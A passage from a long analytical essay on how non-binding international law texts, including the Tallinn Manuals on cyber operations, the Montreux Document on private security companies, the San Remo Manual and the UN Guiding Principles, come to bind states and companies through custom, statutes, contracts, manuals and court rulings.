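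Gary Corn, then the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, described an opposing view, in which sovereignty is the principle behind specific prohibitions and only those prohibitions are binding. They include the bans on force and on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. The British government later adopted a similar position. If Corn's account is right, an operation that secretly alters files in a foreign ministry, without force or coercion, may break no rule of international law. The victim would then have no right to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach.

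Jensen takes a third position. He thinks sovereignty is a principle that states adapt to each domain, and he compares aircraft with satellites. A foreign plane needs permission to enter national airspace, but a satellite may pass overhead without it. States made strict air law after seeing what military aircraft could do in the First World War, whereas the first satellites looked like harmless science. He reads state practice in cyberspace so far as allowing some activity on other countries' infrastructure. Jensen belonged to the group that adopted Rule 4 unanimously, so his view suggests that the experts agreed less than the rule's wording implies.

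Even the experts who agreed that sovereignty is a rule disagreed about how far it extends. Estonia has planned "digital embassies", backups of government data on servers in other countries. Most of the experts thought that a state would violate Estonia's sovereignty if it interfered with this data in a way that affected Estonia's government functions. A few thought that only an operation affecting Estonian territory, or a ship or other platform that shares Estonia's immunity, could do so. No treaty or judgment answers that question. When asked at the launch which part of the manual was most likely to change within five years, Schmitt answered that states would need to clarify their positions on sovereignty.

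### What a state owes when private hackers use its territory

The third rule concerns operations by criminals, activists or other private actors whose conduct is not attributable to any state. The older law is the duty the ICJ set out in the Corfu Channel case, about mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships. The Court did not have to decide how serious the harm must be, or how closely a government must watch private activity that leaves no physical trace.

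Rule 5 of the first manual stays close to the judgment. A state may not knowingly allow the use of cyber infrastructure on its territory for acts that "adversely and unlawfully affect other States". The second group replaced it with two rules that are more detailed. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence to prevent the use of its territory for operations that affect other states' rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations.

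The experts made several decisions to get there:

- They treated the duty as binding law in cyberspace, and nobody in the group contested this.
- They extended knowledge to cases where the state objectively should have known.
- They set a threshold of serious harm, which need not be physical, but admitted that international law does not make clear where the threshold lies.
- They required no monitoring of networks and no preventive measures before the state has knowledge.

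Jensen uses an example to show how little this helps a victim. A terrorist group in state A attacks targets in state C through servers in state B. Neither A nor B has to act until it knows of the attack, and neither has to look for attacks, so they will often find out only when C tells them. By then, C has probably suffered the damage. A and B can still take time to check the claim, and each decides which measures are feasible. C cannot take countermeasures against the terrorists, because they are not a state. C has a claim against A or B only if that state knew, or should have known, and did too little.

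The drafters chose not to add a duty to monitor to the rule, which supports their claim to have avoided *lex ferenda*. But in 2015 the UN group of government experts had accepted the rule itself only as a voluntary norm. States may have been avoiding the question of whether it was binding rather than rejecting the duty, but the drafters were still more certain than the governments that it was existing law.

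### How strong is the claim to restate existing law?

The three rules all depend on the assumption that a general rule of international law covers a new technology unless states make an exception. This assumption is well founded for the use of force, because the ICJ has applied the Charter to all weapons. It is weaker for sovereignty, because states do not always extend a territorial rule to a new domain, as their treatment of satellites shows. A sceptic would require evidence that states accept the old rule in cyberspace, and the experts could produce little because states say and reveal so little about what they do there.

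Agreement among scholars cannot replace that evidence. Tanodomdej cites a 2002 case between Congo and Belgium in which three ICJ judges refused to rely on academic writings to prove a custom when the practice itself was missing. Schmitt's introduction to the first manual concedes that "any claim that every assertion in the Manual represents an incontrovertible restatement" would be an exaggeration. The introduction to the second manual drops that sentence and calls the book an objective restatement of the *lex lata*, although the book's rules on sovereignty and due diligence are more contestable than most of the law of war.

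Both manuals state the law as of a particular date, mid-2012 for the first and June 2016 for the second. The legal scholar Lianne Boer argues in *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* (2019) that the form of a manual requires this. A government lawyer briefing a minister needs to know the law now, so, she argues, a manual must claim to state existing law in order to be useful. She quotes Schmitt telling one audience that the group was a "slave" to *lex lata* and another that states would not accept some of the group's conclusions. Schmitt was convinced that the United States would treat a massive attack on its way of life as an armed attack even if nothing broke and nobody was hurt, though the first group had not been able to agree on that.

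Boer sees a problem with tying the manual to a cut-off date. If states act differently from the manual, the experts can reply that the law has since changed or that the commentary already allowed for another reading. Almost nothing could then refute them except states denying that international law applies to cyberspace at all. Boer overstates the problem a little, because evidence from before the cut-off date could still show that a rule was wrong when the experts adopted it. But such evidence is scarce, for the reasons the experts themselves gave.

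The second manual was largely drafted before hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee, Schmitt told a conference, according to CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 clarifies cyber rules in peace, conflict short of war*. The 2013 commentary had listed the manipulation of elections by cyber means as prohibited intervention, with examples such as planting false news or shutting down one party's online services. The Russian operation in 2016 instead stole and published real emails. By February 2017 Schmitt was describing an active debate over whether this was coercive enough to be unlawful.

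Ingber's criticism, which does not depend on any rule being wrong, is that the event prompting lawyers to interpret the law also shapes who takes part, what they discuss and what they conclude. The attacks on Estonia led to a project on war, so the Tallinn group worked out the law of war in detail first. Human rights law came later and got about 30 pages in a book of more than 600, roughly half of which deals with war. For example, Rule 132 specifically protects medical units' computers, networks and data in wartime, while Rule 35 provides only that people have the same human rights in their cyber activities as they otherwise have.

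A government lawyer could take that vagueness for freedom to act. The risk is greater because the manual also says that in wartime the more specific rule often prevails, and its specific rules are nearly all about war. The method adds to the imbalance, because the experts looked for custom that binds every state, while human rights law consists largely of treaties, which courts and UN bodies interpret. Ingber imagines a "Berlin Manual", led by human rights lawyers, that began with the 2013 revelation that the United States had tapped Angela Merkel's phone. She expects that it would have produced detailed rules on surveillance. Nobody can test that prediction, and she accepts that human rights law may really be less developed for cyberspace. She recommends that the manual include a warning that it does not cover all of human rights law.

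*Give Them an Inch, They'll Take a Terabyte*, an essay in the same issue of the *Texas Law Review*, gives an example. The commentary accepts "countering terrorism" as a legitimate purpose for monitoring online communications, but states have not agreed on a definition of terrorism. The experts required restrictions on rights to be necessary, and a majority also required them to be proportionate, but the commentary leaves states considerable room to judge both. The essay still describes the manual as a restatement and predicts that state practice will fill the gaps.

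Ingber reports the directors' answer that they meant the human rights chapter to alert government lawyers to obligations they might otherwise overlook. That aim is reasonable for a first attempt, but it does not address her concern about how the two halves of the book read together. She also notices a tension in the project as a whole, because its leaders deny pushing the law in any direction, yet they openly want to push states to clarify it, and their own text sets the agenda.

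### Who took part

The first manual lists 19 experts with their affiliations. Sixteen worked, or had worked, at institutions in NATO countries, seven of them in the United States. The other three were in Australia, Sweden and Switzerland. All 13 peer reviewers came from the United States, Britain, Australia, Sweden or the Centre itself. Tanodomdej points out that nobody came from Russia, China, Iran or Israel, all of which have reportedly taken part in cyber operations. She also criticises the selection, because Schmitt had full discretion over it and neither he nor the manuals explain how he chose.

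The national military manuals that the experts regularly consulted also all came from NATO members: Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States. Schmitt explains in the introduction that lawyers generally find these manuals useful, that members of the group had worked on each of them, and that all four are public. He adds that the experts did not treat the manuals as a source of law, and that they drew heavily on the ICRC's study of customary humanitarian law, which does not depend on one alliance. This is a fair defence of the chapters on war, but not of the use-of-force factors, for which the commentary cites mainly Schmitt's own article.

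The organisers responded to the criticism by widening the second group to include experts from China, Japan, Thailand, Israel and Belarus, though most members were still from Western countries. This wider group wrote Rule 4 on sovereignty and the rules on due diligence, but it did not vet the rules on force and armed conflict. Members of the first group approved the revisions to those rules, so Rule 69 remains the work of the original experts.

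Schmitt's main reply to the charge of bias is that the experts acted in their personal capacity and that the manual is not NATO doctrine, although journalists gave the first edition that label. He also writes that the Centre never tried to influence the groups' conclusions. Nobody has shown that it did. But people who share training and a professional culture can reach similar conclusions without instruction, so independence from NATO does not rule out bias.

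The better reply to the charge of bias is that the commentary includes every reasonable position the experts knew of, and that the Hague Process brought them views from Russia and China as well as from allies. This probably limits the bias, but it has a drawback for anyone trying to identify custom. The Hague meetings were unofficial and the commentary does not name the states whose arguments it records, so a reader cannot tell which government, if any, believes that a given reading is the law.

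## By what routes can a non-binding text become binding?

When these texts restate existing law correctly, states already owe the duties they describe. Other parts need a further step before they bind anyone, because some statements go beyond existing law, good practices are only advice, and international law rarely binds companies directly. A non-binding text can come to bind someone, or to govern what people do in practice, by seven routes. This process is called hardening.

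| Route | What has to happen | Whom it binds | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | States generally act in the way described, believing that the law requires it | All states except persistent objectors | Conduct and legal statements from many states, including those most affected |
| Treaty interpretation | All parties to a treaty accept a reading of it | The parties, though the reading is not always decisive | An agreement or consistent practice that takes a position on the treaty's meaning |
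| National statute | A legislature enacts the content | People and companies under that state's law | The act, its drafting history and its enforcement |
| Contract | A client and a company write the content into their terms | The two parties | Clauses, audits, penalties and terminations |
| Military manual | Armed forces adopt the content as instructions | That state's forces | Matching wording, orders and conduct in operations |
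| Court ruling | A judge relies on the text to decide a case | The parties to the case, and sometimes lower courts | Reasoning that would fail without the text |
| Later treaty | States negotiate and ratify a treaty with the same content | The states that ratify | The drafting record and the ratifications |

### Custom

The accepted test for custom is in the UN International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), written for judges and officials. A customary rule needs both a general practice and *opinio juris* (acceptance of that practice as law), because belief without practice is "mere aspiration". Each element needs its own evidence, although a single document, such as a judgment, can supply evidence of both.

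State practice includes statutes, judgments, diplomatic letters and conduct in battle, and can include deliberate inaction. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be universal or old. The practice of states with a particular stake in the subject counts for more. Identifying a rule on navigation, for example, requires looking at coastal states and the states where ships are registered. Breaches do not necessarily defeat a rule, and a government that denies its breach or claims an exception tends to confirm that the rule exists. Conduct that other states don't know about, such as a secret cyber operation, does not count.

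The practice of companies neither creates customary international law nor proves that it exists. Even if every private security company followed the same code of conduct, no customary rule would result. Governments would contribute to one by punishing companies that broke the code, but only if they thought international law required them to.

Suppose that most countries where security companies are registered began to license the export of their services, as the Montreux Document's good practices suggest. That would be general practice, but it would create a customary duty only if governments also accepted licensing as a legal obligation. They could show this by telling one another that the law required licensing and protesting when a country refused. Licensing because voters disliked mercenaries would not be enough. A state that wanted to escape the duty would have to object clearly and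 publicly while the rule was still forming, and keep objecting.

Non-binding texts can help create customary law. The International Law Commission (2022) concluded at its 2018 session that a resolution adopted by an international organisation or an intergovernmental conference cannot create custom by itself. It may be evidence of *opinio juris*, especially if it claims to state existing law, and it may also prompt states to start acting in the way it describes. The wording, the debates and the votes all affect its weight. In 1996 the ICJ found that a series of General Assembly resolutions declaring nuclear weapons illegal did not establish *opinio juris*, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained.

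### What experts' writings count for

Expert manuals count as scholarship and have less weight than resolutions. The International Law Commission considers scholars' writings useful for collecting state practice and showing where it diverges. It also warns that writers sometimes mix the law as it is with the law they want, that they may reflect a national viewpoint, and that the quality of their work varies greatly.

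The International Law Commission's *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025) lists criteria for judging such material: how representative it is, the quality of its reasoning, the expertise of those involved, how far they agreed, how states and others received it, and any mandate the body had. For expert bodies, it adds their method and how the organisers selected their members. The Commission adopted these draft conclusions on first reading on 27 April 2026, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026), so they may still change.

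By these criteria, the Tallinn Manuals do well on expertise and on agreement within the group. They do worse on representativeness and selection, for the reasons Tanodomdej gave. How states receive them is a separate question and probably the most important one, since only states can turn a rule proposed by experts into custom. The draft conclusions also give particular weight to views shared by scholars from different legal systems and regions, and they mention gender and linguistic diversity. Borda, Mandelbaum and Pelliconi (2026), in *The ILC study on teachings as subsidiary means*, argue for a pluralist reading of this part of the project.

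### Agreed interpretation of a treaty

A non-binding text can also affect how lawyers interpret a treaty already in force. Article 31(3) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires an interpreter to take into account (a) any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning or application and (b) any later practice that establishes such an agreement. The International Law Commission explains that the agreement need not be binding, as long as the parties share an understanding of the treaty, are aware of it and accept it.

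States can settle a treaty's meaning by agreeing on an interpretation, but all the parties must agree. The Geneva Conventions have 196 parties, and 61 states support the Montreux Document, so the supporters cannot settle the meaning of the Conventions for everyone else. Their shared view may still count under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, which lets interpreters use supplementary material to confirm a reading or resolve an ambiguity, but it has less weight. Silence from the other states amounts to acceptance only if the circumstances called for a reaction, and few governments would feel obliged to protest against a document presented as changing nothing.

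For a later text to count as an agreement on how to interpret a treaty, the parties must have taken a position on what the treaty means, not just agreed on a practical arrangement. A menu of optional measures is therefore weak evidence of such an agreement. Even an agreement on interpretation is only one factor among several, unless the parties intend it to be binding. It can narrow or widen the possible readings of a treaty, but the International Law Commission presumes that the parties do not mean to amend the text, and finds no general acceptance that practice alone can amend it. This route therefore suits vague duties, such as the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law. It cannot give companies obligations under a treaty that addresses only states.

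### Statutes, contracts and military manuals

A legislature can attach fines or civil liability to a recommendation from a non-binding text. Showing that this has happened requires comparing the act with the text, reading the lawmakers' stated reasons, and checking whether anyone enforces the result. A statute also counts as state practice, but it is evidence of *opinio juris* only if the legislature thought international law required it to act, and legislatures often have other reasons.

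A contract can also make a non-binding text binding, but only on the parties. Fife told the International Law Commission that non-binding agreements between states may have binding effects under national law, and private parties can achieve something similar by referring to a text in their contracts. FIFA, football's world governing body, required bidders for the 2026 men's World Cup to commit to respecting human rights in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. A clause like this counts as hardening only if it has a remedy and the client is willing to use it. A company's promise on its website is weaker, although consumer law may give it some legal effect.

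A military manual binds soldiers through the chain of command. For other states it is evidence of what a government does and believes, and the International Law Commission includes official publications among the forms that *opinio juris* can take. But armed forces adopt some rules as policy because the rules are humane or convenient, and a manual does not always separate these from legal duties. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual presents the legal views of the Defense Department, not necessarily those of the whole US government. The best evidence is a manual that presents a rule as law, together with operations in which commanders followed the rule even when it put them at a disadvantage.

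### Courts and later treaties

Courts can give a non-binding text authority by treating its rules as customary law. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility are not binding, but in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice treated the article on instructions, direction and control as customary law. The Court's judgments bind only the parties to the case, though other courts often follow them. National judgments also count as the practice of the state whose courts gave them. The Commission advises some caution with them, because national judges may lack expertise in international law and may not have heard arguments from other states.

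Courts often cite non-binding texts without relying on them. A court may cite one after it has already reached its conclusion from a treaty or statute. One can test whether the court relied on the text by asking whether its reasoning would still hold without the citation.

A later treaty is the clearest route, because ratification is a formal act with a date. But a treaty may weaken the claim that the earlier text restated existing law, since states sometimes write treaties because they think the law lacks the rule.

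### Why endorsements do not settle it

A count of endorsements does not satisfy any of the seven tests. Five of the routes require a specific act: an enactment, a contract, an order, a judgment or a ratification. Treaty interpretation requires agreement among all the parties. The count appeals to a text's promoters because it is a single number that usually rises.

Custom is the hardest case, because a government's endorsement of a text may well show *opinio juris*, and words can count as practice. The International Law Commission nevertheless rejects the idea that signing a text is enough to supply both elements. It says that a provision in a resolution is not evidence of custom if practice is "absent, different or inconsistent", and that there is no "instant custom". In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ likewise held that even when both parties to a dispute agree on what a customary rule says, the Court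 must check that practice confirms it.

Endorsements are also poor predictors of whether a text will become binding. In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights without a vote. Three years later France, Britain and the United States, which had all joined that consensus, voted in the Council against starting negotiations on a binding treaty on the same subject. The San Remo Manual had no state endorsements, yet navies took up its rules.

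### The Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement

Refugee law protects people who have crossed a border, but in the 1990s no treaty dealt specifically with people who had fled their homes and remained in their own country. Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat whom the UN Secretary-General had appointed to work on the problem, asked a group of lawyers to compile the existing law. They wrote 30 principles, which Deng presented to the UN Commission on Human Rights in 1998. According to the text, the principles are consistent with human rights and humanitarian law. Most of them apply general rights to displaced people. Principle 6, a right not to be arbitrarily displaced, is more of an inference, because no global human rights treaty stated it in those terms.

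Governments did not negotiate the Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement, and a few, including Egypt, India and Sudan, objected to this. But at the 2005 UN World Summit all member states recognised the principles as an "important international framework". By then some countries had used them in national law and policy. In 2004 Colombia's Constitutional Court drew on them to define the minimum rights of displaced people, in a judgment that found the state's whole response to displacement unconstitutional.

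African states then took the treaty route. A 2006 protocol among states of the Great Lakes region required its parties to adopt and implement the 1998 principles. In 2009 the African Union adopted the Kampala Convention, which has been in force since December 2012 and has more than thirty parties. Its preamble cites the principles, and its definition of internally displaced persons repeats their wording. The convention also goes further than the principles, for example by requiring states to hold multinational companies and private military or security companies accountable for arbitrary displacement. In 2018 Niger passed the first national law implementing the convention.

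The principles clearly shaped the content of these laws. The strongest evidence is the 2006 protocol, whose subject was the principles themselves. It is less certain that the principles caused states to legislate. Colombia passed its main law on displacement in 1997, a year before they appeared, in response to its own war. Every region had access to the same 30 principles, but only Africa wrote treaties, and it did so after years of large-scale displacement and with a regional organisation willing to sponsor the negotiations. Most likely, African governments already wanted rules and the principles gave them an agreed draft. That draft probably made the convention quicker to write and closer to existing human rights law.

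### The San Remo Manual

By the 1980s, most of the treaties on combat at sea dated from 1907, before submarines and aircraft had changed naval warfare and long before missiles could hit ships beyond the horizon. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law in San Remo, Italy, brought together lawyers and naval officers, who met every year from 1989 and finished a manual on the law of naval warfare in June 1994. The foreword to a later printing describes the manual as a restatement "together with some progressive development", which is unusually frank for a text of this kind.

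The manual's paragraph 102 shows what that development could involve. It prohibits a blockade whose sole purpose is to starve civilians, or one likely to harm them excessively compared with the military advantage. The second limit adapts a rule from the 1977 First Additional Protocol, which was written mainly for attacks on land.

Britain's 2004 military manual based its chapter on naval warfare largely on the San Remo text and included both limits on blockades. Many other countries have also used the text in their manuals, and it has been used to train naval officers. After Israeli forces boarded a flotilla bound for Gaza in 2010, a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General and an Israeli commission both drew on the text's blockade rules and found Israel's blockade of Gaza lawful. A fact-finding mission for the Human Rights Council applied the same test but found the blockade unlawful,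 because it reached a different view of the harm to civilians.

This is good evidence that the manual affected how officials argue about the law. Evidence of custom is harder to find, because blockades are rare and states seldom give legal reasons for how they conduct them. The *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023), by another group of experts, disputes that excessive harm to civilians makes a blockade unlawful, and treats two of San Remo's environmental rules as aspirations. San Remo evidently did not settle these points, even among specialists. A project to update it is under way, with the ICRC in a leading role.

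Political will explains little of the overlap between the San Remo Manual and national manuals, since governments had shown no wish for a new treaty. A more plausible common cause is that naval lawyers helped write both kinds of text, so some of the overlap would have appeared without the San Remo Manual's influence. The rules that went beyond settled law are a better test of that influence. A navy lawyer who was merely codifying old practice would have had little reason to limit blockades by their effect on civilians, so Britain's adoption of paragraph 102 suggests that the manual had some effect.

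### Business and human rights

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are only partly a restatement. In 2004, governments declined to adopt a proposal by UN experts to give companies direct human rights duties. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, then spent six years consulting governments, companies and campaigners and produced 31 principles. The first part restates the duty of states to protect people from abuses by companies. The second sets out a responsibility of companies to respect human rights, which Ruggie based on social expectation and kept separate from legal liability. Companies should carry out human rights due diligence by identifying the harm they may cause or contribute to, acting on it, tracking the results and reporting on them. This is a process for managing a company's own risks, and differs from the due diligence duty that international law places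 on states.

Three legislatures turned this process into law:

- **France** passed its duty of vigilance act in March 2017. It applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, which must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm in their operations and supply chains. The Constitutional Council struck out the fines but left civil liability. In 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, and the appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025.
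- **Germany** passed its supply chain act in 2021. It has applied since 2023, and since 2024 has covered companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. A federal agency can impose fines, but the act creates no new civil liability.
- **The European Union** adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in June 2024. It was to cover EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million, and included civil liability and a duty to adopt climate transition plans.

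The EU began to scale back the directive before it applied to any company. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify it, and in April the EU postponed its start. An amending directive, which entered into force in March 2026, limits it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and turnover above €1.5 billion. The amendment also removes the EU-wide rules on civil liability and the duty to adopt climate plans, and caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover. Governments have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029. In Germany, too, the cabinet approved a bill in September 2025 to abolish the reporting duty in the supply chain act.

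A more direct route is for national judges to use a non-binding text to interpret a broad duty that already binds companies, which requires no new statute. In 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45% by 2030. It used the Guiding Principles to interpret the general duty of care in Dutch tort law, and held that they were relevant whether or not Shell had committed itself to them. The appeal court overturned the 45% order in 2024 but agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions.

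The case that the Guiding Principles helped bring about legislation is strongest for Germany. The government adopted a national action plan in 2016 to implement them, with a target for half of companies with more than 500 employees to be carrying out due diligence by 2020. A survey that year found that only 13% to 17% met the standard. The governing parties had promised to legislate if the voluntary approach failed, and they did so. In France, the immediate pressure for a law came from the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people, many of them making clothes for Western brands. French campaigners and members of parliament might well have pursued a law without the Guiding Principles, but it would probably have looked different.

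The EU's retreat shows the limits of that influence. The Guiding Principles were the same in 2026 as in 2024, and no government had withdrawn its endorsement, but EU politics had changed. Business groups complained about costs, EU leaders made competitiveness a priority, and in May 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for the directive to be scrapped. The remaining obligations were still modelled on the due diligence process, but governments decided how many companies would have to meet them and what the consequences of failing to do so would be.

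## Did the Montreux Document change what states and security companies do?

The Swiss government now counts 61 states and three international organisations (the European Union, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe) as supporters of the Montreux Document, up from 17 states in 2008. New statutes and contract terms are better evidence than this count that the Document has changed anything. The best evidence would be a record of how armed contractors treated civilians before and after 2008, but no such record exists for most wars. *Privatizing War* (2022), a study by the American NGO Center for Civilians in Conflict, found that organisations monitoring civilian harm almost never list private companies separately and often analyse them together with non-governmental armed groups.

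### Who joined and who stayed out

A government joins the Montreux Document by sending the Swiss foreign ministry a diplomatic note. In DCAF's template, the government "hereby expresses its support". A government does not have to change any law before joining or report on its progress afterwards.

Most states that support the Montreux Document joined early. The Swiss FDFA's *Participating States of the Montreux Document* listed 60 states in July 2025, of which 32 joined between 2009 and 2013 and only 11 have joined since. Of these 43 later supporters, 31 are European, counting Cyprus and Georgia. Only five of the 60 are African, although much of the recent controversy over private fighters concerns Africa.

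Whether the states that hire armed contractors joined matters more than how many states joined overall. Of the ten states that CIVIC names as hiring them in 2022, the United States, Britain and China support the Document. The other seven (Russia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the Central African Republic, Libya, Mozambique and Syria) are not on the Swiss list.

Russia's absence matters most because of the Wagner Group, a private force led by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Wagner fought in Ukraine from 2014 and later operated in Syria, Libya, the Central African Republic, Mozambique and Mali. In March 2022, Malian troops and foreign fighters killed about 500 people in the Malian village of Moura, according to UN investigators. Witnesses and Western governments identified the foreigners as Wagner fighters. The Kremlin denied any link to the group until June 2023, when President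 Putin said the state had fully financed it.

That admission does not settle whether Wagner's crimes were legally Russia's own acts. In its Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because the evidence did not show effective control of the operations in which they were committed. The Montreux Document restates this strict test, which benefits governments that keep their orders secret. After Prigozhin's death in August 2023, Russia's defence ministry took over much of Wagner's work in Africa with its own force, the Africa Corps, whose conduct is much easier to attribute to Russia.

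Geneva Academy's *New Publication Examines the Effects of Private Military and Security Companies* quotes the researcher Robin van der Lugt, who argues that the Document and the industry's code of conduct suit commercial markets and fail to address groups that serve a state's geopolitical aims. Legally, this is only half right, because Russia already owes most of the duties in Part One, even when it secretly controls the company. The criticism fits Part Two much better. Its advice on vetting, contract clauses and penalties helps a client that wants its guards to behave, but is useless to one that hires them because it can deny what they do.

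### National law after 2008

Two reports examined supporting states' laws for the Document's fifth anniversary in December 2013. Buckland and Burdzy wrote the more positive one, *Progress and Opportunities, Five Years On*, for DCAF with funding from the Swiss foreign ministry. Only 20 of the 48 states that then supported the Document answered their questionnaire. The United States, China, Iraq and South Africa did not, so they relied on other sources for the countries with the most experience of the industry.

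Even so, they found six weaknesses:

- **Permitted tasks.** Laws were often vague about what companies may do. US rules keep "inherently governmental" functions for officials, but the definition is so loose that agencies could still hire armed guards for convoys and prisons.
- **Work abroad.** It was often unclear whether laws on security companies applied outside the country.
- **Resources.** Most states had an office responsible for licences or contracts, but many of these offices probably lacked the staff and money to do the job.
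- **Standards.** Officials gave more weight to price than to past conduct or training, and minimum training standards were commonly missing or unenforced.
- **Monitoring.** Governments did not check systematically whether companies kept to their licences and contracts.
- **Accountability.** Gaps in criminal, civil and corporate law kept victims from getting justice.

The report also concludes that most supporting states regulated companies effectively at home. But the Document is about armed conflict, and the companies that prompted it were working abroad. The EU had about 50,000 private security companies with a combined turnover of about €23 billion. Existing rules there similarly covered guarding inside member states but left companies selling military services unregulated.

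Much of the law that Buckland and Burdzy describe cannot be a result of the Document, which was agreed at Montreux in September 2008. The occupation authority in Iraq issued its rules for security companies in 2004. South Africa's parliament passed its ban on fighting for private gain in 2006, and the government had still not brought the act into force in 2013. The annual US defence act became law in October 2008, but Congress had been working on it for months. It included a non-binding "sense of Congress" that security contractors should not do inherently governmental work in combat areas, and that soldiers should ordinarily provide security in the most dangerous public places.

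Afghanistan changed its rules on private security companies after joining the Montreux Document. In 2010, President Hamid Karzai ordered the companies to disband, and a state-run guard force took over much of their work. Private firms could still advise and train, but they could not keep guards or weapons. Karzai's motives were domestic, however, and he probably would have acted without the Document.

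The critical report came from a human rights centre at American University in Washington. According to *Montreux Five Years On* (2013), a summary by the Spanish NGO Novact, the report found "mixed" progress, with some states doing well in some areas and others lagging behind. The Initiative for Human Rights in Business' announcement, *Shadow Report Launch* (2013), refers to "significant and ongoing challenges". The two reports largely agreed despite coming from opposing sides, which makes the finding more credible.

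Later work suggests that the gaps persisted. In 2014 the supporting states set up the Montreux Document Forum, where officials share experience and national regulators have their own network. DCAF's *Mapping study on Montreux Document outreach and implementation* (2017) still examined how the Forum could help states build effective oversight. CIVIC interviewed 42 people in 2021 for its research on the Central African Republic, Libya, Mozambique and Iraq, and concluded that too few states had adequate rules. It singled out companies registered in one country and working in another, a problem DCAF's researchers had identified eight years earlier.

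American courts also lack clear jurisdiction over contractors who work abroad for civilian agencies such as the State Department, a gap that complicated the Nisour Square prosecutions. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to close it, but none has passed.

Switzerland is the clearest case of a government turning the Document into a statute. In September 2013 its parliament passed a law on private security services abroad, which took effect two years later. The law forbids companies based in Switzerland to take a direct part in hostilities abroad, and requires them to declare foreign assignments to the foreign ministry in advance and to join the industry's code of conduct. This counts as hardening by statute because the law has binding duties and penalties and the foreign ministry had led the Montreux talks. But Switzerland is not one of the industry's main bases, and its government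 was the most likely to legislate because it had spent years on the subject.

### From a code to contracts

After 2008, the Swiss government sought commitments from the companies themselves. In November 2010, 58 of them signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which commits them to standards like those in the Document. Guards may use firearms only in self-defence, to protect others from an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly grave crime that threatens life. Companies must vet and train their staff, report incidents and offer a complaints procedure.

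By September 2013 about 700 companies had signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. That month companies, governments and NGOs founded the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva to certify and monitor companies and handle complaints. The three groups have equal numbers of seats on its board. Only about 135 companies became founding members, which suggests that roughly four in five signatories were not yet willing to accept supervision. Some may have been small firms that could not justify the fees.

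The association can suspend or expel a company, but cannot fine it or compensate its victims. Few governments are members. According to ICoCA's *Shaping Private Security Governance in the Americas* (2026), Uruguay joined in 2024, Belize in late 2025 and Panama in early 2026. Uruguay had supported the Montreux Document for 15 years before joining, and Panama for seven.

Technical standards gave clients requirements to check security companies against. In 2012 ASIS International, an American association of security professionals, published a standard called PSC.1 with Pentagon funding. It sets out the management procedures a security company needs in order to respect human rights, and it cites the Montreux Document and the Code as its basis. The International Organization for Standardization published a similar standard, ISO 18788, in 2015. Accredited outside auditors certify companies that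 meet these standards.

Governments then used their buying power:

- The **Pentagon** made compliance with one of the two standards a term of its contracts for security work abroad.
- The **State Department** announced in 2013 that it expected to require ICoCA membership for its next worldwide contract to protect diplomats, and it later did.
- The **British government** decided not to license the industry. It adopted PSC.1 as its standard in 2012 and asked for certification and ICoCA membership when it hired guards for dangerous countries.
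- **Switzerland** wrote the Code into its 2013 law.

These contract terms are the strongest evidence that the Document affected companies. A security company that ignores the standard can lose its largest customers, a more immediate threat than anything in international law. The wording of PSC.1 is also easy to trace to Montreux. But the Document was probably not the only cause. In January 2008, before the Document existed, Congress had ordered the Pentagon to regulate its armed contractors because of what had happened in Iraq. Without Montreux, the Pentagon would probably still have adopted a standard, but it might have had less to do with international law, and fewer foreign governments might have used it.

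Certification and contract terms also have limits. Auditors check a company's procedures and a sample of its sites, and the company pays them. A certificate therefore shows that a company has rules on the use of force, but it is much weaker evidence that its guards follow them in the field. Contract terms work only on companies that want contracts from these governments, so they gave Wagner no reason to change.

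Most of the evidence on whether guards behaved better as a result comes from Iraq. *Commercial Military Actors and Civilian Victimization in Africa, Middle East, Latin America* (Penel and Petersohn, 2022) cites a 2011 study by Petersohn, which found that tighter regulation in Iraq substantially improved how contractors used force. After Nisour Square, for instance, the State Department put cameras in convoy vehicles and sent its own agents along. This is good evidence that supervision by a client works, but the department introduced these measures in 2007, the year before governments adopted the Montreux Document.

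*Private Militaries and the Security Industry in Civil Wars* (Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski, 2020) uses data on companies' human rights and fraud violations in Iraq from 2003 to 2019. It links membership of a professional association with fewer human rights violations. This fits the idea behind ICoCA, but companies with good records have the most to gain from joining such a body, so firms that were already careful may have been more likely to join.

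In an article for the association's blog, Petersohn (2023) compares friendly fire (accidental attacks on one's own side) by contractors and soldiers in Iraq. He uses friendly fire because detailed figures on the killing of civilians are hard to get.

| Force | One incident for every | Average casualties per incident |
|---|---|---|
| US troops | 420 people | 0.25 |
| Iraqi troops | 347 people | 1.19 |
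| Private contractors | 453 people | 0.86 |

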